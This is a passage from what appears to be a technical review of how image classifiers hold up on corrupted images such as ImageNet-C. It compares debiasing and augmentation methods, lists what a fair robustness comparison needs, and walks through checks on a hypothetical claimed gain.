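Later studies also find that networks can rank differently on corruptions than on other shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 networks, dividing each one's accuracy on ImageNet-C by its clean accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet alone improved this score for both convolutional networks and transformers. Self-supervised networks with only a new final layer generally scored lower than ordinary supervised ones, but did better on a group of tests that included sketches and renditions. Fine-tuning all their layers improved most of the qualities that Hesse and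 colleagues measured.

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), several vision transformers ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural test sets. The fine-tuned network scored 75.5%, one trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and three trained by distillation (imitating another network) scored between 70.7% and 71.2%. The first two scores come from a single run each, so the ranking is tentative.

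Evidence since 2020 has qualified the original finding but not reversed it. Some gains on simulated corruptions carry over to renditions and, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found, to blurry photographs. There is little sign that they carry over to new photographs of ordinary scenes.

### The gaps between families

The next table lists the main gaps. A positive gain is an improvement, measured in percentage points of accuracy or points of mCE. Gains are comparable only within a setting, because the backbone, baseline or use of test images differs between settings.

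| Setting | Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes, ResNet-18, accuracy | ReBias | 54.2 | 57.5 | 3.3 |
| | Learning from Failure | 54.2 | 57.8 | 3.6 |
| | Stylized-ImageNet | 54.2 | 61.1 | 6.9 |
| | Mixup | 54.2 | 61.5 | 7.3 |
| 48-network test, ResNet-50, accuracy | Stylised and ordinary images | 41.1 | 46.9 | 5.8 |
| | Shape-texture debiasing | 41.1 | 48.3 | 7.2 |
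| | Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 41.1 | 50.0 | 8.9 |
| | AugMix | 41.1 | 50.8 | 9.7 |
| | DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.1 | 59.5 | 18.4 |
| CrossNorm paper, ResNet-50, mCE | CrossNorm and SelfNorm | 80.6 | 69.7 | 10.9 |
| | AugMix | 80.6 | 68.4 | 12.2 |
| Adapted to test images, ResNet-50, mCE | Re-estimation | 76.7 | 62.2 | 14.5 |
| | Robust pseudo-labelling | 76.7 | 50.5 | 26.2 |
| More pretraining data, ConvFormer-B36, mCE | ImageNet-21K first | 46.3 | 35.0 | 11.3 |

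The table has no direct comparison of ReBias or Learning from Failure against DeepAugment with AugMix, the strongest augmentation, so we do not know how far either debiasing method is from it. In the table's direct comparison for shape-texture debiasing, that method is about 11 points less accurate than DeepAugment with AugMix.

DINOv3 (mCE 19.6) is left out of this comparison because it has no matching baseline. It differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size, data, training method and input resolution, so the difference between their scores wouldn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

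### What a comparison needs

A new method's place in the ranking is believable only if the comparison includes the following.

1. The same backbone, data, optimiser and training budget for the method and its baseline. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 differ by 8.5 points of mCE, and a change of optimiser moved StyleAugment by seven points of accuracy. Training length can matter as much. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, one distilled network improved from 64.5% to 70.7% on ImageNet-C between epoch 145 and the end of its training.

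2. A strong augmentation baseline, with and without the new method. AugMix is the minimum, and DeepAugment with AugMix is better. A method may improve a plain network only by doing what augmentation already does, as the overlap between stylisation and TrivialAugment suggests.

3. An adapted baseline, labelled as such because it has used the test images. Adapting the debiased network as well would show whether its advantage survives once the normalization statistics fit the corrupted images.

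4. Clean accuracy, since a network can improve on corrupted images just by being more accurate in general. It can also become more robust at an unacceptable cost on undamaged ones.

5. All 15 corruptions at all five severities, listed separately. An average can hide a method that works only on noise. It can also hide changes in the ranking as the damage gets stronger, which *CNS-Bench* (2025) found when it compared networks at seven levels of contrast. The four extra corruptions should stay out of the final average.

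6. Both mCE and plain accuracy, from the same image files and test code. Gavrikov and Keuper state that a simple linear transformation connects their averages to the original score, but this isn't exact, because mCE weights the corruptions unequally and their average also includes the four extras.

7. Corruptions that don't resemble the training augmentations. PixMix is 6.5 points behind DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-C and 8.2 points ahead on ImageNet-C-bar. For networks trained on web images, LAION-C is a better choice because its distortions are rare online.

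8. Natural shifts, ideally including new backgrounds and scenes, because those are what debiasing claims to address. ImageNet-A needs care as a measure of improvement. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so the standard network in the 48-network study scores 0.03%. A second ResNet-50 with ordinary training scores about 1.9%, which looks like a gain even though nothing about the method has changed.

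9. Repeated runs, with a rule for choosing the epoch that doesn't use the test set. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $k$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. Yang and colleagues' eight runs on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, which suggests an $s$ of about 1.2 points. With three runs per method, the standard error is then about one point, and a gain of less than two points is hard to tell from chance.

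### Testing an invented claim

Suppose a paper reports that a new debiasing method lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 70. If the corruption errors all fell by the same amount, accuracy on corrupted images would rise by about 5.3 points, from 39% to 44%. That gain would be substantial and probably too large to be chance, but it wouldn't show that removing a bias caused it.

The first figure to check is 76.7, the published score of a network from 2019, because the authors may have copied it instead of measuring it. They should train a plain ResNet-50 with their own optimiser and number of epochs, and test it with their own code. If this control scores 73, then 3.7 of the 6.7 points came from the training or the test pipeline, and only 3 came from the debiasing method. Those 3 points correspond to about 2.4 points of accuracy, which could be within the variation between runs.

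Higher clean accuracy could explain some of the remaining improvement in mCE. If a network's error on clean images falls by one percentage point and corruption still lowers its accuracy by the same number of points, its mCE falls by about 1.3 points. If the new method raises clean accuracy by one point over the control, less than 2 points of the mCE improvement remain as a sign of better robustness.

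The separate corruption errors might show a narrower improvement. A 6.7-point fall in mCE is a total fall of about 100 points across the 15 corruptions. The invented method could achieve this by lowering each of the three noise errors by about 33 points and leaving the blur, weather and compression errors unchanged. The network trained on speckle noise has an mCE of 68.3, lower than the invented method's, and most of its improvement is on the noise corruptions.

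Even if the whole gain is real, a score of 70 is weak next to 65.3 for AugMix and 53.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix. The useful experiment is to combine the debiasing method with these augmentations. If adding it lowers AugMix's score only from 65.3 to 65, debiasing contributes almost nothing to a network that already has good augmentation. If the score falls to 60 with the same training budget, debiasing does something that AugMix doesn't, and it is worth studying despite its poor score alone.

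Re-estimating the normalization statistics on the test images lowers a plain ResNet-50's mean corruption error to 62.2 without retraining. This result belongs in a separate column, next to the debiased network's error after the same adaptation. If both errors are near 62, debiasing had mostly compensated for badly scaled features, and adaptation does that with less computation when the test images arrive in suitable batches.

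The last check is whether accuracy also rises where a debiasing method ought to help most, on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. If accuracy rises on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-C-bar, the training images probably resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. If it rises on both but not on the photographs, the method may be useful augmentation, but there is little evidence that it removed a bias.
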